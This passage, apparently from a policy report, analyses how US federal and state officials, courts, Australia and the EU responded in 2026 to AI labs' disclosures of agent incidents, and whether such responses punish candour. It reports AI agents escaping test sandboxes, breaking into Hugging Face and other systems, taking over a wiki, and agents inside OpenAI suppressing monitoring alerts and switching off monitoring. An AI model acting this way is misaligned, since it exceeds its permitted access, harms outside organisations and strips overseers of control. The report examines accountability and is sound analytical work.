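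The letter placed little burden on OpenAI, because a letter can't stop a test by itself and a company that expects a lawsuit has to keep the relevant documents anyway. The attorneys general were complaining about the break-in. They relied on press reports and Hugging Face's technical account as well as OpenAI's own post, and they stressed that OpenAI had traced the attack to its own models only after Hugging Face had detected it and gone to the FBI. They would probably have written much the same letter if Hugging Face had identified OpenAI as the source. OpenAI's admission did reveal that it was responsible, which Hugging Face had not known on 16 July, but OpenAI could hardly have counted on staying anonymous once the FBI knew about the attack.

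The officials addressed the letter only to OpenAI, four days after Anthropic had published its account of three intrusions. If they had wanted to punish disclosure itself, they could have targeted Anthropic too.

The request to stop the tests is harder to defend, because a company that stopped would have fewer incidents to disclose but would also know less about what its models can do. The attorneys general could instead have asked OpenAI to prove before each test that its sandboxes were sealed, which would have dealt with their complaint while letting the tests continue.

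### When did the FTC investigation begin?

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. A person with knowledge of the inquiry said the agency would examine whether the companies had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, and would probably look at harm to consumers from rogue AI systems, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*.

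The starting date matters because an investigation that predates a disclosure can't have begun as a response to it. The same person said that the FTC had taken early steps before OpenAI's disclosure in July. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, which relays Reuters, also reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson started the investigation before that disclosure. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that it started before the OpenAI model went rogue. Other accounts are less precise about the date. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency launched the investigation "this summer", and Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, relays a report that it had been under way for months.

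The FTC most likely began in June or early July, which would fit all of these accounts. This isn't certain, because the claim rests on unnamed people, possibly the same person each time, and agencies like to appear ahead of events. Nobody has published a dated document that would settle the question. An earlier disclosure, such as Anthropic's risk assessment of February 2026, could also have played a part, but the FTC hardly needed a disclosure to start asking questions. In 2023, under President Biden, it sent OpenAI a 20-page letter asking about its security practices, its handling of personal data and how it developed its models.

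The July disclosures shaped much of what the FTC is now investigating, though they probably did not cause the investigation. By October the FTC was asking specifically about safety incidents, and most of what it knew about them must have come from the companies' own reports.

### Documents, testimony and an outside evaluator

On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. These are compulsory requests for evidence that an agency can make before deciding whether to sue. The FTC asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing material could support a deception case under section 5 of the FTC Act. A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court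 to enforce the demand.

The demand for testimony from Anthropic executives followed on 26 October. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the demand became public on the same day as Anthropic's application to sell shares, in which the company warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

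The FTC's plan to question top executives was older than the public filing, although the timing looks suspicious. The person who described the investigation on 30 September had already mentioned the plan. The agency also sent similar demands to people at other, unnamed AI companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. It has not confirmed whether OpenAI's executives are among them, according to UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives*. If the FTC had questioned Anthropic's leaders but not OpenAI's, it would need to justify the difference, because OpenAI's known incidents were more serious. Even then, Anthropic's disputes with the administration would explain the difference better than its incident reports, since OpenAI had published incident reports too.

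The investigation also includes METR, an independent non-profit research group that both companies used to analyse incidents involving their agents. METR is an odd target for an inquiry into consumer harm because it studied the incidents and didn't run the tests that caused them, so the FTC most likely sees it as a witness. The FTC Act mostly covers for-profit organisations, so the agency would struggle to accuse METR of an unfair practice, but it can demand documents from anyone who holds relevant evidence. It reportedly planned to send demands to third parties later, but it is unclear whether METR has received one.

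Even a demand for evidence can be retaliation. In August 2025, a federal judge blocked an FTC civil investigative demand to Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, after finding that the agency had probably issued it to punish the group for its reporting on Elon Musk's platform X. The FTC appealed. No comparable evidence about METR has surfaced, so retaliation in its case is only a suspicion. Whatever the motive, the prospect of a 50-page demand may make an evaluator with a small staff hesitate to examine the next incident, and may make a developer hesitate to give the evaluator access.

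### Ferguson's view of liability

The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports Ferguson's suggestion that developers should be liable for the harm when their instructions in a cybersecurity test lead to a hack. At an event in September, he said he avoided "anthropomorphizing" AI tools, and that when someone tells a tool to do something and it obeys, people don't ask what to do about the tool. According to Infobae, he also said the companies' logs showed their systems following instructions rather than acting on their own.

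Under Ferguson's approach, a developer is liable for the conduct whether it discloses it or not, so the approach doesn't itself punish disclosure. It fits Anthropic's three July intrusions reasonably well, because people had told the models to break into something, though not into real companies. It fits the visa applications less well, because nobody told the model to submit a real form. Section 5 also suits this approach better than the federal hacking law does, because the hacking law requires intent.

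Ferguson also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, which demands immediate reports from developers. A developer that complies is therefore reporting to a group that includes the head of the agency investigating it. The Force has announced no limit on how he may use what he learns there, so a careful lawyer would assume that the FTC may use a report to the Force as evidence.

By 4 November, the FTC had not announced any formal action against OpenAI or Anthropic, or a date for the testimony. No complaint, settlement or fine appears to have followed by 4 December. FTC investigations often take years, and some end without any public result.

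### The October suits over ChatGPT

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, the same day as the FTC's demands. Some reports give nine states, possibly because they include Florida, which had sued earlier. The suits concern a different subject from the disclosures. According to the Associated Press, the states allege that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

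Florida's case shows that the states' complaints about ChatGPT did not depend on the July disclosures. A developer that had never published an incident report could have faced all of these suits. The state sued on 1 June, seven weeks before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The Florida Attorney General's Office had by then also opened a criminal investigation, after prosecutors read ChatGPT conversations with the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025.

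### California's case against OpenAI

California's suit is about the incidents themselves. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta, a Democrat, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta claims that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems. He says this violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also claims that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

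The nuisance claim is more ambitious. California has used this law successfully against companies that promoted lead paint, which was already on the walls of people's homes. Here the state refers to possible attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks, but OpenAI's agents are not known to have damaged any of these. The state will have to persuade the court that a repeated risk is itself a public harm, and that this harm outweighs the value of the tests.

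Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the alleged nuisance, return money it obtained unfairly and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. But California courts can count each misleading communication to the public separately, which is how Johnson & Johnson ended up owing about $300 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. An order to change its practices could still cost OpenAI more than the penalties.

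Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. The state alleges that the company promised strict controls and constant oversight of its experimental tests, and contrasts that promise with the company's own accounts. Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, and a research report a month later which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes OpenAI's earlier admission that it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers thought important. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta also points out that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings help him argue that the break-in was foreseeable.

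OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office called it "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. Both statements can be true, since the state's main allegation is carelessness, and a company can be careless about preventing an attack that no employee directed.

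The complaint also covers a period after OpenAI announced tighter security. The state alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. If the state can prove it, this episode may damage OpenAI more than the break-in, because OpenAI could no longer claim that the danger was new to it.

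### Eighty incidents or twenty-seven?

The state's most quoted allegation is that, by the time of the suit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators that there were more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. Bonta's office blurred this distinction by calling the Hugging Face break-in "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". The complaint instead refers to losses of control during testing, which could include an agent that left its sandbox and did nothing more.

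The gap of more than 50 incidents supports the state's claim that OpenAI withheld information, but doesn't prove it. OpenAI may have regarded some incidents as trivial, or may still have been checking them. The public can't tell, and the state alleges that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that, according to the complaint, the company responded to subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. No court has tested these allegations.

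OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical report, an independent report the company had commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

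He is right that the suit names only OpenAI, although Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked outside systems. But this comparison is evidence against retaliation. Anthropic is based in the same city as OpenAI, has published several incident reports and faces no known California suit over them, so publishing such reports can't have been enough to make Bonta sue. OpenAI's case differs in the scale of the Hugging Face attack, which allegedly involved about 700 agents over two and a half days, and in the company's alleged refusal to answer questions. The state also had a financial reason not to sue OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

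The legal basis is also ordinary. California regularly uses its Unfair Competition Law against companies in other industries, and Bonta compared the duty he wants to enforce to those of car and toy makers. On the public record, his suit is enforcement. Internal messages showing that his office chose OpenAI because its reports had embarrassed the state would change that assessment, but no such evidence has emerged.

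### Australia and the European Union

In addition to Prime Minister Albanese's criticism, Australia's government opened an investigation into the Medicare intrusion, which would be normal whoever had revealed it. The incident has also had consequences in the United States, where California cites the agents' access to non-public data on Australian government websites. Bonta's office refers to "government databases storing sensitive health information". If this means the Medicare portal, the description exaggerates the incident, because that portal holds aggregate statistics.

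OpenAI notified European Union authorities of the Hugging Face break-in. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them for breaking the rules. No Australian or EU penalty over the incidents appears to be public.

The table applies the four tests to each response.

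| Response | Adverse act? | Apparent cause | Treatment of other developers | Legal basis | Retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House committee invites Amodei, 2025 | Barely | Anthropic's report on an attack that used Claude | Committee also invited two other executives | Congress' power to hold hearings | No |
| Letter from 15 attorneys general | Mild | Hugging Face break-in | Addressed to OpenAI only, though Anthropic had disclosed too | State consumer and privacy laws | No |
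| FTC demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | Mild | Inquiry that probably began before July, then the incidents | Other companies received demands for testimony; names unknown | Section 5 of the FTC Act | No sign of it |
| FTC's inclusion of METR | Unclear whether it has received a demand | Unexplained | Unknown | Power to demand evidence from third parties | Impossible to tell yet |
| State suits over ChatGPT | Serious | Alleged harm to users | Not relevant, since the suits don't concern the incidents | State consumer laws | No |
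| California's suit | Serious | Unsafe tests, alleged false assurances and alleged withholding | No known suit against Anthropic or Meta over similar incidents | Unfair Competition Law; public nuisance | No sign of it |
| Australia's investigation | Mild | Entry into the Medicare portal | Unknown | Investigation of access to a government system | No |

### Did developers that came forward fare better?

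Anthropic disclosed its intrusions and visa applications before any outsider did, whereas others exposed OpenAI's biggest cases. If officials reward early disclosure, they should have treated Anthropic more leniently, and the states did. Anthropic is not known to have received a letter from the fifteen attorneys general or to have been sued by a state over its incidents. But the FTC sent both companies demands on the same day, and Anthropic is the only company whose executives it has confirmed it wants to question.

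This is weak evidence that coming forward helps, because OpenAI's incidents were also larger. A state that considered only the damage, and not who spoke first, would have made the same distinction between the two companies.

Much less is on record about the incidents at Google and Meta. Neither company is publicly known to have received an FTC demand or been sued by a state over these events, though either could be among the companies that the FTC has not named. The authorities may have known less about their incidents, or the incidents may have been minor. But an executive who looked only at the public record could conclude that the companies that published the least attracted the least official attention.

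### Do these responses discourage candour?

The strongest argument that developers are punished for disclosing is that Bonta has used OpenAI's own technical reports, research and old warnings as evidence against it. OpenAI's count of lost agents may be the most discouraging example. A developer could produce such a count only by searching its records, and one that had never searched would have had nothing to tell investigators. The suit could therefore discourage companies from looking for incidents as well as from reporting them.

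The opposing argument is that officials are punishing unsafe tests and concealment, and that a company shouldn't be able to escape the law by publishing a blog post first. As far as anyone can tell, this is right about the officials' motives. Bonta's complaint is partly that OpenAI disclosed too little. If OpenAI had published all 80 incidents and answered the subpoenas fully, he would have lost his argument about the 27, but he could still have sued over the unsafe tests and the promises of constant oversight.

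So far, the pressure has not visibly stopped any company from disclosing misbehaviour. OpenAI published a detailed account of the break-in three weeks after the attorneys general wrote to it, and published unflattering findings in October and November, while Bonta was investigating. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false homicide tip nine days after the FTC confirmed its investigation. But nobody can count the reports that companies decided not to publish, and all of these disclosures came before California sued.

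The effect of disclosure probably depends on the type of incident. When an agent enters someone else's system, the victim or a group like Transluce may find out, so a developer that stays quiet also risks a charge of concealment. Few outsiders could have discovered that agents inside OpenAI were able to switch off their own monitoring. OpenAI could have kept that finding to itself at little risk, but it disclosed it, and the finding is now in California's complaint.

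## Has the federal government punished an AI company for other things it said or refused?

The federal government has probably punished an AI company for such speech or refusals once, though two federal courts disagree. In early 2026 the Trump administration tried to cut Anthropic off from all federal business. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits, and had argued its case in public. In August a judge in California ruled that the administration's action was unlawful retaliation for speech. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a narrower order against Anthropic and found that the company's speech was not the reason for the order. Neither case concerned an incident report, but a developer deciding whether to publish one will want to know how officials treat companies that displease them.

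### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

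These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

Both sides argued their case in public in January and February. Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on these uses, and the press quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Congress created that designation mainly with sabotage in mind. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in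 good conscience" agree.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company's leaders "Leftwing nut jobs". About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with it. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes.

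### The government's reasons

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, set out the analysis behind the designation under the first statute in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen in stages, as the company insisted on terms stricter than the law and asked for a role in approving operations, then behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) uses media reports that Anthropic placed in the record to identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

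The government's best argument is that the military needs suppliers it can depend on, because a commander can't stop in the middle of a fight to find out whether a supplier objects to a lawful order. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. The government also pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that officials acted only after it refused the clause.

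This is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a poor one for forbidding a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll, which Hegseth's announcement, as worded, did. Michael's conduct also undercuts his memo. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### How a court tests for retaliation

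The First Amendment restrains the government from punishing a company for its speech, as it does for a person. A court works through the claim in order:

1. Did the company engage in protected activity, such as speaking on a matter of public concern?
2. Would the official act discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak?
3. Was the speech a substantial motivating factor in the act?
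4. If the company proves all of this, can the government show that it would have done the same thing anyway?

The burden of proof moves to the government at the fourth question. It must show that it *would* have acted without the speech, not just that it *could* have.

When the government acts as an employer or a customer, courts give it more latitude. They weigh the speaker's rights against the government's legitimate interest in running its operations. This approach comes from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a case about a teacher who criticised his school board. The Supreme Court extended it to government contractors in 1996.

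Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case on 27 August, found that Anthropic passed the first three steps. On the first, she found that the limits on military AI are a matter of public concern, and that a company doesn't lose its protection because it is negotiating a contract on the same subject. The government did not dispute the second step. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than 100 business customers had contacted it in alarm. On the third step, Lin relied on the officials' statements, including Michael's complaint about the press.

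She then held that the government had failed the fourth step. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years, while giving the company a high security clearance, and nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. The government had also dropped its main technical claim, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. It now relied on the possibility that Anthropic would secretly tamper with a future version. Lin observed that Anthropic could not have removed that risk by signing the contract.

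The judge decided that the *Pickering* balance did not apply, because a ban on private companies' dealings with Anthropic goes far beyond a customer's choice of supplier. She thought the government would have lost even if it had applied. In her preliminary ruling in March, reposted online as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she had already called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

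The third step seems right, since Michael listed hostility in the press as a reason for the designation, which is strong evidence. The fourth is a closer question than Lin's order suggests. Hegseth threatened nearly all the measures on 24 February, before Amodei's public refusal, and Anthropic could apparently have avoided them by signing. He did not ask the company to stop talking. This suggests that refusing to sign mattered a great deal, though Amodei had by then been criticising the Pentagon's position in public for weeks. Because both the refusal and the speech were causes, the result depends heavily on who must prove what would have happened without the speech, and the law puts that burden on the government.

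### Why the appeals court disagreed

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit considered only the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The judges upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Business Today's *DC appeals court Pentagon blacklist against AI startup Anthropic. What it means?*, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because of its "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential". Given that finding, the retaliation claim fails at the third step.

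The two statutes define a supply chain risk differently. The statute in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The other covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to disrupt its function, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain* explains. The D.C. Circuit majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's motives but held that they were irrelevant.

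Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that the majority found sufficient. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. Both pieces of evidence look weaker in Lin's account. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The assertion about the operation came from one executive's remark to a software vendor, and the record does not show what worried the executive.

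The majority argues more convincingly that, because Anthropic openly trains its models to refuse some requests, a commander may reasonably fear that the next version will refuse an important one. But every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that is enough to justify a designation, an official can choose which developer to designate, and the statute will not help a court tell a genuine security judgment from a grudge. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a related objection in dissent, writing that a contractor would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

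This reading of the statute could affect disclosure too. Developers routinely describe in their system cards what they have trained a model to refuse. The Pentagon could now cite those descriptions as evidence of a supply chain risk.

### Where the litigation stands

| Act against Anthropic | What it did | Court ruling | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive, 27 February | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | California: unlawful retaliation | Injunction bars agencies from carrying it out |
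| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | California: unlawful retaliation, and beyond his authority | Blocked |
| Designation under the "adversary" statute, 3 March | Excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | California: unlawful retaliation, and unsupported by the evidence | Blocked |
| Designation under the "any person" statute, 3 March | Excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain | D.C. Circuit: lawful | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

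Both rulings can stand because they concern different orders, but the defeat matters more to Anthropic's customers than the victory. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) puts it, "the government only had to win once". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises defence contractors to treat the surviving order as an active requirement.

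On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have answered by 4 December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are limited evidence for a prediction.

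Michael's memo did not cite an incident report among its reasons. The nearest link to disclosure came later, from outside the government. In November, a Trump-aligned think tank urged the court to refuse the rehearing and used Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models against the company, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*. No official has to adopt the think tank's argument.

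Michael, who treated hostility in the press as a reason to distrust a supplier during the dispute, is now designing the process through which developers are to report incidents to the government. Nothing public suggests that he will hold reports against the companies that file them, but a developer that wants to report privately to his office and also publish an unflattering account has some reason to hesitate.

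### The export restriction of June 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude models, reportedly through an export-control letter sent only to Anthropic. The company suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Blocking users abroad would not have been enough, because the controls can also cover foreigners inside the United States. A company that doesn't know its customers' nationalities may have to withdraw a model from everyone.

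The best argument for the restriction is that the models were dangerous. Anthropic had briefed officials on its earlier Mythos model before giving outsiders access, and the model's hacking ability had alarmed the officials. Two weeks after the June directive, the administration also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. If officials restrained two rival companies' strongest models in the same month, a policy about capabilities explains their actions better than a grudge against one company.

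The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic received a legal order, while OpenAI agreed to a request. Anthropic was also in court against the same administration. Those facts justify suspicion but don't establish a motive. Better evidence would be a letter that named no specific danger, or a decision not to act against an equally capable model from a friendlier company.

Such a letter would be hard to challenge in court because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary rules that let courts set aside unreasonable agency action. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, including one for retaliation, but it has fewer ways to make the department explain its decision.

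This episode is closer to disclosure than the Pentagon dispute was, because Anthropic had told officials how capable its models were. A developer could correctly conclude that describing a model as dangerous invites restrictions on it, but that is to be expected. A company that warns the government about a product can't fairly call it punishment when officials take the warning seriously, although their restrictions could still be broader than the danger requires.

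### The warning in Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic warns in its October prospectus that officials might target it over its policy statements. The warning is one of the prospectus's risk factors, which are legal warnings about what makes the shares a risky investment. If a prospectus omits important information that it should have included, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them, so lawyers list almost anything that might plausibly go wrong.

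Nobody has tested this warning the way a judge tests evidence. Anthropic also had an interest in describing scrutiny as selective, even though the scrutiny included a federal investigation that covered several other companies. But Anthropic could point to a federal judge's ruling, two months before the warning, that the government had retaliated against it. The court rulings are better evidence of whether that happened, because they rest on sworn declarations and internal government records.

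### Would the test protect a company that published an incident report?

In the first section's invented case, a federal department cancelled Tern's $40 million contract because of its report on false hospital appointments, and spared its rival Larch, which had disclosed nothing. Tern would have a strong claim. Its report concerned the safety of a technology used on the public, which is a matter of public concern. The department might call the report commercial speech, which gets less protection, but a company's account of its own failures is hardly an advertisement. Losing $40 million would discourage most companies from publishing another report, and the letter shows that the report was a motive. At the fourth step, the department could say that the contract let it cancel for any reason. That doesn't show that it would have cancelled without the report, and its treatment of Larch suggests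 that it would not have.

Because a cancelled contract is a customer's decision, a court would probably also apply the *Pickering* balance, and the department would need a legitimate interest that the report had damaged. Embarrassment wouldn't be enough, but the department might win if Tern had published details of a secret system or broken a promise of confidentiality. For a developer that works on classified projects, the contents of a report are therefore a greater legal risk than the decision to publish one.

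Tern's claim would be much harder to prove if the department wrote a more careful letter, citing only the appointments and a security clause. Tern would then have to show the motive from timing and the department's treatment of Larch. Anthropic had an unusual advantage because the president and the defence secretary posted their anger online. In a separate 2026 case brought by federal employees' unions, an appeals court found that hostile remarks in a sheet of talking points were not enough, because the government would have issued the disputed order anyway on national security grounds.

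A criminal charge would be even harder to challenge. In *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), the Supreme Court held that someone who sues over a retaliatory prosecution must show that the charge lacked probable cause. If Tern's own report supplied the probable cause, the claim would usually fail. In 2019, the court made an exception for arrests when the authorities do not arrest others who did the same thing but did not speak. Tern would want a similar exception for prosecutions. It could use Larch as evidence, but only if it knew that Larch existed.

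Even if Tern won its claim, it might not recover all its losses. A court could set the cancellation aside, but under *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) Tern could not sue the officials personally for damages over the retaliation. A small developer that depended on one federal contract might also go out of business before it won a court order. Anthropic won its first order 27 days after Trump's post, with a large legal team and support from former judges and military officers.

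## Does voluntary disclosure make developers accountable?

Voluntary disclosure makes developers partly accountable. Outsiders learned a good deal from it about what went wrong in 2026, though often late, and some companies then answered outside researchers' questions and paused work. But a developer still chooses which questions to answer, and outsiders mostly have to rely on its own account of what it has stopped or fixed.

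Accountability has four parts:

1. Information: people outside the company learn what happened.
2. Answers: the company has to answer questions that it didn't choose.
3. Consequences: something follows from the answers.
4. Correction: the company fixes the fault.

Tern, the invented developer whose model booked 300 false hospital appointments, supplied information when it told the hospital and published a report. If the hospital asked whether the model had done the same elsewhere, Tern could refuse to answer. It could also promise to stop its tests, and nobody outside the company would know whether it had. An honest company might do well on all four parts without any law, but outsiders couldn't distinguish it by its report, because a dishonest company could publish the same one.

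### What outsiders learn, and when

A victim, a prime minister and an outside research lab each revealed one of OpenAI's incidents before the company did. Another case is more awkward for OpenAI because its officials already knew about it. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI's agents had taken over the wiki in the spring and that the company had chosen not to disclose this. OpenAI's reason was that it had already reported similar behaviour. It also acknowledged an intrusion into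 RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after third parties had made it public.

OpenAI has also published damaging facts that outsiders could hardly have found. In its August report on the Hugging Face break-in, it disclosed that an internal team had noticed by 26 May that models under test were reaching the open internet (Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). That was more than six weeks before the break-in began. The public learned of this three months after the team did, too late for the information to help Hugging Face.

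Like OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Voluntary disclosure has therefore produced a lot of detailed information, but not reliably on time. Timing has been least reliable when a company could regard an event as nothing new.

### OpenAI's disclosure timetable

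On 16 September, 11 days after acknowledging the wiki case, OpenAI set itself deadlines. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* commits the company to tracking, investigating and disclosing cases of misalignment. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", often because it had waited to collect several cases in one report (ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*).

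The process starts when an employee flags a case. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether anyone outside the company was affected, and whether to tell the public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the three tracks that follow:

| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
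| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex; may involve notifying third parties | None fixed |

According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, the six-day target applies to incidents "deemed 'ready for disclosure'". The six days therefore seem to start when OpenAI decides that a case is ready, which may be long after the incident or its discovery. If so, the target does not limit how long staff can take to classify a case.

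The exceptions are broad. OpenAI may publish a preliminary notice about a complex case but withhold the full details for legal or security reasons, or to give someone time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. Allowing time for a fix is ordinary good practice in computer security, but it is harder to accept that the worst incidents have no deadline. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on the slowest track.

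OpenAI also decides which cases are worth reporting. It prioritises new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety (IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026)). These are sensible criteria for a research journal, because other developers learn little from a tenth example of the same problem. They suit accountability less well, because the owner of a website affected by the tenth example would still want to know about it. Under these criteria, OpenAI could probably have kept quiet about the wiki too.

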